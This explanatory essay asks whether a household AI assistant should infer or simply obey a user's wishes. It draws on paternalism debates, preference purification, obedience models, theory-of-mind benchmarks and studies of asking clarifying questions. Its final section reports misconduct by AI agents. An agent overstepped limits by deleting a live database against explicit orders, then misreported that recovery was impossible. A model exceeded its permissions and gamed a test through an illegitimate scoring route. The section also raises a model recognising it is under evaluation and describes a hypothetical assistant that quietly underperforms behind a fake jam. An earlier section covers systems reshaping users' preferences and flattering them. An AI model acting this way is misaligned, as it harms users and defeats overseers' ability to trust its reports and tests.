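Delay makes most sense when the assistant can't tell whether Ana is thinking clearly, for example because she gives the instruction in tears at midnight. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes Joel Feinberg's view that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or if it needs to intervene temporarily to find out whether it is. Similarly, the assistant could bag the papers, tell Ana that it will put them out in the morning, and do so unless she objects. If it didn't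 tell her, the delay would be deceptive. Even an open delay can hurt her, because she may not be able to bear having the letters in the house overnight if they came from someone who abused her. And if the assistant delays again every time she repeats the instruction, it is refusing to carry it out.

An outright refusal is easiest to defend when Ana could easily do the job herself, because the assistant is then only declining to help. If she can't lift the bag, its refusal also keeps her from getting the job done.

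Recent work on language models offers some support for warning people. *SIGMA* (2026), which concerns training models from a written specification, includes a principle that a model should point out risks a person may not have considered and then respect her choice. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) argues that overly restrictive answers drive people to give up on a system or find ways around it, while uncritical compliance neglects a duty of care. It criticizes existing approaches for treating safety and autonomy as a binary choice and leaving the options in between largely unspecified.

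The wording of a warning also matters. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes replies that ask people what matters most to them and others that explicitly leave the decision with them. Other warnings are disguised persuasion. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions.

Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, argues that people's autonomy depends on understanding, competence to decide and voluntary action, and that the perceived authority of AI systems can undermine it. If the assistant tells Ana there is a 90% chance she will regret her decision, she may simply defer to that prediction. The assistant could instead tell her that the letters are in the pile, which gives her something she can judge for herself.

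### The dispute over preference purification

A defender of overriding Ana could say that she really wants the letters kept, and that tiredness or anger made her say otherwise. Economists use the term "preference purification" for trying to work out what someone would have chosen without such errors. In the version Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler popularized, the preferences that count are those a person would act on with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

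Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats each person as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this inner chooser would form its preferences, or why it would have a settled preference in every case.

In one experiment, students who had just received a free coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational because both groups could go home with the same things, but it does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

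Infante and colleagues also imagine a man called Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better, he can take the more prominent one without making an error in reasoning, so removing Joe's errors has not revealed a preference. SuperReasoner could adopt one arbitrarily to be consistent, but there would be little reason to call it Joe's.

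Reflection doesn't necessarily uncover a hidden preference either. The statistician Leonard Savage once found that his choices between some hypothetical gambles broke the rules of his own theory of rational choice. He described the gambles to himself differently, changed one of his answers, and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this reasoning led to the uniquely correct answer. Ana's regret could similarly depend on chance. She might miss the letters if she spends tomorrow looking at photographs of her sister, but not if she spends it at work.

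The assistant is like a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict one another. Some economists propose correcting the answers for known biases, such as treating the step from a 99% chance to certainty as larger than the step from 10% to 11%. Infante and colleagues accept that a doctor might reasonably adjust the answers this way to reach a decision, and they call this regularisation. They object to the claim that the patient held the adjusted preferences all along. The assistant has less justification than the doctor for relying on reconstructed preferences, because it can ask Ana what she wants.

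Defenders of behavioural welfare economics, the field that uses preference purification, reply that the field does not need an inner chooser. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed comparing the choices a person makes in different circumstances. If she prefers one option in all of them, a planner should respect that. If her choice varies, the planner may discard choices she made when she could not properly attend to or process the information, but must accept any ambiguity that remains.

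*On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that this method withstands Sugden's criticism. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) also identifies limitations in Sugden's alternative. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by treating rationality as structural (for example, whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than as a process of reasoning inside her. Sugden maintains that most of the field still relies on an inner rational agent, and that people's opportunities take priority over their welfare.

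The two sides agree on many cases an assistant would face. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who buys identical electricity at a higher price has made a mistake. The assistant could disregard an instruction that Ana gave without knowing the letters were there, by Bernheim and Rangel's method. But suppose she wants the letters gone when she is angry and kept when she is calm. Unless anger prevents her from taking in the facts, neither side gives the assistant grounds to decide that her calm wish is the real one.

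### When disobedience pays

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when a robot that infers a person's preferences serves her better than one that follows her orders. In their model, the person knows her own reward function and gives the robot an order in each round, but her orders contain Boltzmann errors. The robot estimates her reward function from her orders so far and takes the action that is best by that estimate, even if she ordered a different one. The "autonomy advantage" is how much more reward this robot earns on average than one that always obeys.

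Suppose Ana tells the assistant whether to bin or keep each sheet in a pile, and her orders match her wishes 88.1% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. An obedient assistant then handles 88.1% of the sheets correctly. If she wants the same thing done with every sheet, an assistant that infers her wish will eventually handle all of them correctly, but to gain those 11.9 percentage points it has to disobey 11.9% of her orders.

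Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot's model of a person is correct, a robot that infers what she wants as well as possible never does worse on average than one that obeys her. Obeying every order is the best policy only if she is perfectly rational. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by inferring what she wants, but it learns more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence of her wishes.

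The advantage can disappear when the assistant's model of Ana is wrong. Suppose the pile contains advertisements and a few letters, and the assistant cannot tell them apart. It concludes that Ana wants everything thrown away and treats each order to keep a letter as a mistake. If more than 11.9% of the sheets are letters, it makes more mistakes than an obedient assistant would. If losing a letter is ten times as bad as keeping an advertisement, and Ana makes mistakes equally often with both, obedience is better once letters exceed about 1.3% of the pile.

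Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations that described each action by features the person's reward might depend on. Robots whose models lacked some relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the true model, but eventually gained the full advantage over an obedient robot.

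If an assistant's model of what a person wants has too few features, the assistant will never follow some orders. Suppose the model scores Ana's old theatre programmes only by how many she keeps. Unless she is indifferent to them, the best plan under that model is to throw out all of them or none. Ana tells the assistant to throw out half, because she wants to keep the ones from evenings with her sister. No reward function in the model makes this the best choice, so the assistant won't do it however often she repeats the order.

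Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy: a robot that ignores its prior and infers the preferences that make the person's orders most likely. This robot follows her first order whenever any other inferring robot would, and its actions don't change if it is wrong about how error-prone she is. In the test, the robot obeyed for ten rounds and checked, for each order, whether it would have chosen that action if it had seen only that order. With a good model, it nearly always should. If it often wouldn't have, its model was probably missing something, so it kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when its model lacked features, and just as well otherwise.

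They conclude that machines should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience. Their model measures success only by the person's reward function, so it gives no weight to Ana making the decision herself unless that function includes it. If she values having the last word and the assistant's model of her preferences omits this, the assistant's model is missing a feature that counts against every act of disobedience.

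### Changing the person to fit the prediction

A machine that can change what someone wants could satisfy her by making her easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem. Russell and Dragan, who helped develop the assistance game, are among the co-authors. In their model, θ covers everything in a person's state of mind that affects how she evaluates things, and it can change at every step:

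T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, given the current ones and the machine's action a.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further showing at 100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings, each made at the time, gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three rounds, so it converts him. The result depends on which Bob's judgement counts:

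| Whose judgement counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it has at least three rounds |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it has only one round |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one |
| Every Bob he could become must prefer the result to inaction | Does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind. They find that each either encourages influence people may not want or makes the system impractically cautious. Making a system plan less far ahead removes only some incentives for unwanted influence. Clickbait, for example, gets attention immediately and loses users' trust only later, so a short-sighted system has more reason to use it. They also liken the usual way of training chatbots to letting the final Bob judge, because people rate answers after reading them. A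 chatbot can then get higher ratings by flattering people or hiding information from them.

Predicting regret has a similar weakness, because it relies on how Ana will feel later, which the assistant can influence. If the assistant refused to throw the letters away, it could keep mentioning her sister until Ana was glad it had refused. If it obeyed, it could persuade her that the letters had never mattered. She would be satisfied either way, so her satisfaction would not be evidence that it had chosen well.

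A system can learn to influence people in this way without an explicit model of their minds, but such a model gives it more ways to do so. *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) studies simulated agents whose interests partly conflict. In one game, a seller tries to infer a buyer's preferences from the buyer's behaviour. A buyer that can predict the seller's inferences pretends to be interested in the item it likes less. A seller that can predict this pretence largely ignores the buyer's behaviour, so its beliefs about the buyer's preferences change little.

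Alon also found that agents with high levels of theory of mind could see intentions in random or harmless behaviour, which resembles paranoia. In the proposed defence, an agent notices when others stop behaving as it predicts and switches to a fixed protective strategy. The threat of this switch reduced deception, even by agents that could reason more deeply.

These are artificial games, but people have similar reasons to hide their preferences. If Ana suspects a shop's assistant will use her interest in a fireproof box to raise the price, she may pretend not to care about it. She has no reason to pretend with an assistant that serves only her, but she needs to know which kind she is dealing with.

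### The privacy cost of a better model

An assistant that knew Ana better would make fewer mistaken predictions, but it would have to collect more evidence about her. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Dawn that uses screenshots of a person's computer to infer why she does things. Language models turn the screenshots into factual observations, group those that conflict or form a recurring pattern, and propose a motive for each group. They then repeat the process on the motives. For example, someone who juggles administrative tasks may tend to overcommit if she also volunteers for extra work, but may be procrastinating if she has left more important tasks unfinished.

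On a rating scale from −3 to 3, these inferences averaged 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an earlier method. For accuracy, they averaged 1.30, compared with 1.72 for the earlier method. Twelve people then let Dawn observe their computer use for at least four days. Across 35 tasks, actions based on the inferences addressed participants' underlying needs significantly better and were just as immediately useful.

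Read strictly, the requirement gives an assistant a reason to collect this kind of evidence about everyone it serves, and no reason to stop. The assistant might infer from the record that Ana is afraid of her sister, which she has told nobody. That inference could harm her if an employer or insurer saw it, even if it was false. The screenshots would also include messages from her sister, who never agreed to this.

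*AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* describes autonomy as closely intertwined with privacy. Ana may become less willing to hesitate or change her mind if she knows the assistant will treat doing so as evidence of what she wants. Under the threshold reading, the assistant needs much less information about her. If it asks whether she wants to keep her sister's letters, she decides whether to disclose that one fact.

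### Limits on what the assistant may do

Defenders of inference can reply that literal obedience also harms people. In the example above, an assistant that obeyed Ana immediately would have had an 80% chance of destroying letters she had forgotten were there. Defenders can also point to safeguards that make inference less dangerous.

One safeguard is consent. If Ana has asked the assistant to stop her from making rash decisions, it isn't being paternalistic when it does. This becomes difficult when she withdraws the request. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

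Mill thought that people should generally keep their engagements, but that almost all of them, except those about money, should leave some room to back out. If Alice can cancel her request immediately, however, the request won't help her when she is tempted. She could agree in advance to a short waiting period, such as an hour, after which the assistant would follow her later instruction. This would give some weight to both instructions.

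In Ana's case, the assistant can mostly rely on confirmation and reversible defaults. It asks her about the letters and leaves the bag where she can retrieve it until the bins go out. But defaults can also steer people. Sunstein and Thaler recommended displaying healthy food at eye level in cafeterias, and Dworkin asks whether such nudges manipulate people by distorting how they reach decisions. If the assistant keeps everything unless Ana insists twice, she may end up with a house full of paper that she has asked it to remove.

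Ana also needs a way to contest the assistant's inferences. The design by Zhao and colleagues could help, because it stores each inference with its supporting evidence. If the assistant predicts that she will miss the letters because she reread them in March, she can explain that she was only looking for an address. This protects her only if the assistant can accept the correction. If it treats every objection as a further sign that she is upset, she cannot correct it, just as people could not correct the alien that distrusted calm speech. When the decision is hers, the assistant should therefore follow her answer, even if it still expects her to regret it.

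## How well current AI systems read intent and ask about it

An assistant has to realise when it needs to ask Ana what she wants, and then do what she says. A system that is otherwise good at reading people can fail at either step. It might solve puzzles about what characters in a story believe, but have little idea what Ana in particular would want. It might know her habits well, but not notice that "clear the desk" has two meanings. Or it might ask her, get a clear answer and shred the letters anyway. Researchers mostly test these abilities separately, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

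### Questions about other minds

Many tests of theory of mind in language models derive from the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists designed for children. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to her own box. To pass the test, a child must answer that Sally will look in the basket, because she still believes the marble is there.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in early 2023 that language models had begun to pass tests like this. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, soon showed that trivial changes could make GPT-3.5 fail them. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that Sam would expect chocolate. Ullman argued that a few failures of this kind should count for more than a high average score.

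Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, was stricter. It had 40 tasks, each with eight variants of a story, and a model had to get all eight right to solve a task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, while the best earlier models solved 20%. The new test answered part of Ullman's objection, because the character's belief was true in some variants and a model that always predicted a false belief would fail.

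A different weakness matters more for an assistant. Gu and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote very short stories such as one in which a woman picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, although the crisps inside have gone mouldy. GPT-4o could nearly always tell that she was unaware of the mould. It was much worse at using this fact. The researchers then reminded it of its earlier answer and prompted it to reason about her state of mind first, with these results:

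| Question | GPT-4o unaided | With reminder and prompting |
|---|---|---|
| What will the person do next? | 49.5% | 93.5% |
| Was what she did reasonable? | 15.3% | 94.7% |

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may need no reminder. But the gap shows why quiz scores are weak evidence of how well a model will assist people. A household assistant has to consider, without being prompted, whether Ana knows that her sister's letters are in the pile, and then let the answer change what it does.

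A correct answer can also have a simpler cause than reasoning about minds. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) describes an experiment in which people responded faster when an on-screen figure had the same view as they did. Psychologists long took this as evidence that people automatically adopt other people's perspectives. Researchers later replaced the figure with an arrow and got the same effect.

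Failures on these tests can mislead as well. Three-year-olds did much better on the Sally–Anne test once experimenters removed the "curse of knowledge", the bias that comes from already knowing where the marble is. If the standard test partly measures this bias in children, it is hard to be sure what it measures in a language model.

Some researchers want to replace the tests. At a workshop in January 2026, the psychologist Geoff Bird called for abandoning inadequate benchmarks (proceedings in Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026, *ToM4AI 2026*). Bird regards generalising a person's traits from one context to another as the core of theory of mind. This is closer to what an assistant would need to meet the requirement. An assistant that has seen how Ana treats her sister's letters should have some idea of how she would treat a box of old photographs. Stories about marbles don't test for that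 ability.

### Predicting what people do next

In newer work, machines predict actions. A world model is a system's internal simulation of how its surroundings will change, and most world models simulate only physical things. *Mental World Modeling* (2026) argues that a purely physical model predicts "the wrong action for the right-looking scene", because people act on what they believe, want, intend and feel, and on what they think is socially permissible. It proposes a general framework that includes these mental variables in the simulation from the start, whereas many systems add them only afterwards, to explain a prediction already made.

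Suppose the assistant moves Ana's letters from the desk to the hall box while she is at work. A model that tracks only physical objects has the letters in the right place but could predict that she will go to the box to get them. A model that also tracks her beliefs predicts that she will go to the desk, find it bare and perhaps think the letters are lost. When she later opens the box, the letters have not moved, but her beliefs change and so does what she will do next. The model therefore has to update its descriptions of the house and of Ana together.

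The idea of a mental world model predates *Mental World Modeling*, which appeared in July 2026. A review from that January, *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, already used the term for a structured representation of people's internal states. According to the review, researchers tended to study these states separately, for example by modelling only beliefs, and nobody had produced a mathematical framework that joined the mental and physical sides. *Mental World Modeling* took up the same problem.

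According to gen-ai.news' *World models that ignore human beliefs predict the wrong actions* (2026), relatively weak language models that used the framework could outperform stronger ones that did not. The hardest part was modelling how physical and mental states change together. The framework's benefit fits the results in *SimpleToM*, where the model did far better once it had to consider the mental state explicitly, and those of inverse-planning systems that do the arithmetic outside the language model. Part of the weakness of current systems may therefore come from how engineers use them, which would make it easier to fix.

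However, an AI can predict people's actions well without knowing what they want. The theorem about planners and rewards showed that many different sets of wants can produce the same behaviour, so even perfect action prediction would not meet the strict reading of the requirement. Prediction is still of practical use to a threshold assistant. If it can predict that Ana will look for the letters on the desk, it can leave her a note there.

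### What one particular user wants

An assistant can only partly infer what a person wants from general knowledge of people. Most people would keep a sister's letters, but Ana might not.

*UserBench* (Qian et al., 2025) tested whether models could find out a user's preferences through conversation. A simulated user asks for help with travel plans, starting with a vague goal and revealing preferences gradually, often indirectly. For instance, a traveller might mention an early meeting without asking for a flight that lands the night before. On average, the models' answers matched everything the user wanted only 20% of the time. Even the best model uncovered fewer than 30% of the user's preferences by actively asking.

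These were models from the first half of 2025, so the scores probably understate what current ones can do. But REVOIR, from 2026, still missed more than 40% of users' hidden preferences in its cooking tasks. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but in both, the AI fell far short of identifying everything a user wanted, even for one trip or one meal. Both tests also used language models to play the users. A simulated traveller has a fixed list of preferences and answers consistently, which makes the task easier than it would be with someone who is still deciding what she wants.

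Evidence from real use is rarer. SAMI is an AI agent that has been used in Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science for ten semesters and has served more than 11,000 users. It reads the posts in which students introduce themselves and suggests classmates with similar interests. In the volume edited by Alon and colleagues, its developers Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel write that users frequently asked for corrections to what it had recorded about them, sometimes because their circumstances had changed and sometimes because the language model had misread them. For example, a student who wrote, "I am an AI researcher in Atlanta, but I was born in Seoul," could get suggestions for people to meet in Seoul.

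Kim, Islam and Goel propose adding a second layer to SAMI that examines how the first one reached its conclusion. When the student objects, this layer finds the step that went wrong, replaces "Seoul" with "Atlanta" in the agent's records, and explains the correction to the student. This puts the right to contest an inference into practice, and it suits the continuing reading well. It can work because SAMI's bad suggestions are obvious to the student and do no lasting harm, which is not true of every assistant's mistakes. If the assistant misread Ana's post and shredded a paper as a result, she could correct its records afterwards but would not get the paper back.

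SAMI's mistake is also basic, because the student had stated both facts in one sentence of plain English. A system that can misread where someone lives should not put much confidence in a theory of their deepest values built from thousands of such readings, although better language models should make such errors less common.

### Noticing that something is missing

An assistant will not ask Ana about her papers unless it notices that her instruction doesn't say what should happen to them. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into parts and had a simulated user reveal one part per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when models received the whole instruction at once.

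When the researchers put the same parts into a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original wording, so rephrasing explains little of the drop. Most of the drop came from the models filling in missing details with assumptions, attempting a complete answer too early, and then relying on that answer even when new details contradicted it.

This is probably the most direct experimental support for the idea behind the requirement, that a system should find out what someone wants before it commits itself. But it supports the idea only where waiting has little downside, because the simulated users were going to supply the missing parts anyway and nothing went wrong while the model waited. The experiment also suggests a second remedy, making systems better at dropping a first guess. An assistant that had boxed Ana's papers on a wrong assumption could then unbox them when she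 explained.

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) tested coding agents on real bug reports with important details removed. Some agents had only the shortened report, while others could also question a simulated user who had the full version. Asking questions improved performance by as much as 74%, but the models rarely asked unless the researchers encouraged them to. They also had trouble telling shortened reports from complete ones, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best at this, reached 84% accuracy.

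How useful an accuracy of 84% is depends on how often requests are ambiguous. Suppose the figure holds for clear and ambiguous requests alike, and 10 of Ana's next 100 requests are ambiguous. The assistant asks about roughly 8 of those and about 14 of the 90 clear ones, so nearly two thirds of its questions are unnecessary.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the stakes. In the desk example, asking improved the expected result by 3 when the assistant considered both wishes equally likely, and a needless question reduced it by 1. With those numbers, asking at every sign of ambiguity is worthwhile if more than about 6% of requests are ambiguous. Below that, Ana would be better off with an assistant that never asked and always stacked the papers neatly. The threshold is lower if a wrong guess could destroy something, which is another reason to treat the shredder differently from the box.

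Developers can easily make an assistant that asks too little or too much. It learns to guess if they reward it only for finishing tasks. If they test it only on ambiguous requests, it can get full marks by always asking, but the paired tasks in *AgentAbstain* prevent this.

A system first has to decide whether to think about the person's mind at all. Gurney complains that researchers have worked on how machines should reason about minds but largely neglected when they should. ASIST, an American military research programme, set out to build AI coaches with something like theory of mind for search-and-rescue teams. But people could do the experimental tasks well without much social interaction, so the coaches were useful but had little need for that ability. In simulated negotiations, reasoning about what others think about one's own thoughts helped in unpredictable settings. It was a drawback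 in simpler ones, because it used computing power and could lead to a false conclusion if the reasoning stopped at the wrong level.

Gurney's answer is a causal model of when reasoning about minds is worthwhile. Its inputs are how complex the situation is, how much the parties' information differs, whether a direct solution exists, and how capable the reasoner is. If both sides have the same information, the machine has nothing to infer and should not try. The model also allows a machine to reject its own conclusion about someone if that conclusion seems implausible in context. Gurney developed the model for conflicts between two parties, and so far it is theoretical, with experiments still to come.

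Still, the point applies to Ana's desk. An assistant can wash a dirty coffee cup or move papers away from a leak without working out what she wants. If it had to infer her wishes before every action, it would waste effort where inference couldn't help, and each unnecessary inference would be another chance to make a mistake.

### Reading "that's not what I meant" from brain signals

Questions interrupt people, so some researchers are looking for ways to detect a misunderstanding without asking. In September 2026, KAIST, a South Korean research university, announced Neural Value Alignment, a method it developed with Microsoft Research Asia. The method uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp sensors.

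The researchers start from the same ambiguity that makes inverse planning difficult. Someone who picks up a cup may want to drink from it or hand it to somebody else, and someone who is thirsty may reach for the cup, pick up a bottle or ask for a drink. The researchers therefore measured the brain responses of people watching an AI system perform tasks. They found one signal when the system had misunderstood the goal, another when it had the right goal but pursued it in an unexpected way, and a third pattern when both errors happened together.

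A deep learning system learned to tell these signals apart. If the system detects an error of method, the AI keeps its estimate of the goal and tries another way of reaching it, but if the error is about the goal, the AI reconsiders what the person wants. For Ana, this would separate "I wanted the letters in the drawer, not the box" from "I never wanted you to move them", even though she might just take the letters out of the box in both cases.

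The researchers tested the complete loop, in which the AI corrects itself, only in simulation. When the person's goal suddenly changed, the AI adapted faster than versions that used only one of the signals or only observed behaviour. It also coped with some missing signals. KAIST's announcement includes no figure for how accurately the system reads the signals, so it is hard to judge how well it would work with a real person in a kitchen.

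In *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs*, a neural network used EEG data to distinguish "very satisfied" from "very dissatisfied" readers with 81% accuracy. The test was favourable because it compared only the two extremes and used data from the same people for both training and testing. The paper therefore treats the result as a proof of concept, not an estimate of accuracy in everyday use.

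Even 81% would not be enough for a machine to act on automatically. *When a brain interface should undo a command* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) explains that when most commands are right, even a low rate of false alarms can spoil more commands than the detector fixes. It discusses another experiment from November 2026, in which Paul Weger and colleagues recorded signals from inside the brains of ten people being treated for epilepsy while they played a simple racing game. A detector could reverse lane changes it identified as unwanted, and two of the participants played with this correction switched on.

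Suppose Ana's assistant gets 950 of every 1,000 actions right, and a detector correctly classifies 81% of the right actions and 81% of the wrong ones. The detector would catch about 40 of the 50 mistakes but also flag about 180 actions that were right. If the assistant undid every flagged action, about 190 actions would end up wrong instead of 50. Automatic undoing would help only if the assistant was wrong more than 19% of the time, and Ana would probably want to replace an assistant that unreliable. It would be safer for the assistant to ask Ana about flagged actions, though more than four in five of those questions would be unnecessary.

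Better sensors would improve these numbers. But the signals in the KAIST experiment arise when someone watches the machine do something wrong, so the machine has to act first. Brain signals could make it quicker to correct, as the continuing reading requires, but it still wouldn't know what Ana wants before it begins. They would also expose reactions she might prefer to keep to herself, including ones she would overrule on reflection.

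### Acting on the answer

An AI system can also go against a user's explicit instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, reported such a case. He was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from ordinary-language requests. He had told the agent repeatedly, partly in capital letters, to change nothing without his permission. It then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin recovered the data by rolling the database back, which the agent's messages had wrongly described as impossible.

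The agent didn't need theory of mind here, because Lemkin had stated his wish outright. It may have lost track of the instruction during a long conversation, or an apparent fault in the database may have outweighed it. The agent wrote that it deleted the data because it panicked, but a language model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause. Replit responded by separating the databases that developers experiment on from the ones their customers use. This tool restriction would have worked whatever the agent had inferred about Lemkin.

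A single incident cannot show how often such things happen, and newer models seem better at staying within their instructions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), which introduced that model, describes a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the test, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

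*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions how much results like this show. It discusses a test in which OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted a second, illegitimate way to score. GPT-5.6 Sol used the illegitimate way most of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never tried it. But in at least half of the runs, Astra's written reasoning discussed how it would be graded, and the post argues that the model probably recognised the situation as a test. If so, Astra may have behaved well because it could tell what the testers were looking for.

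That possibility complicates the requirement, because a machine that is good at inferring what people want can also infer what its examiners want. The ability that is supposed to make it safe therefore makes tests of its safety harder to interpret. A perfect score is weaker evidence of safety when the model can recognise the test, though this doesn't show that Astra would misbehave elsewhere.

An assistant could also fail someone by doing less than it can without saying so. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to shred some old bank statements, but its training has left it reluctant to destroy financial records. It shreds a few sheets, falsely reports that the machine has jammed, and leaves the rest. Better inference would not prevent this, because the assistant held back only after it understood what she wanted.

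The assistant's reluctance might be reasonable, for example if she could still need the statements for a tax inquiry. The problem is that it hid its objection. If it had told her, she could have argued with it or done the job herself. Instead, it reported a jam, so she will make her next decision on false information.

Gurney similarly observes that people often act against what they know. A player may understand the best strategy in a game and abandon it out of habit or emotion. Gurney's model therefore measures how accurate someone's beliefs about others are, not their behaviour. That is sensible for studying theory of mind, but a person who relies on an assistant cares about its behaviour. A rule that the assistant must infer what she wants before it acts constrains only its beliefs, so an assistant could satisfy the rule completely and still do the job badly on purpose.

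It would also be hard to catch. Someone checking a log can see whether an assistant asked before it used the shredder, and Lemkin could see that his database was gone, but an invented jam looks much like a real one in a report. A tester could expose the difference by giving the assistant the same work under two descriptions, only one of which it objected to, and comparing the results. Ana can't make that comparison because she has only one desk.
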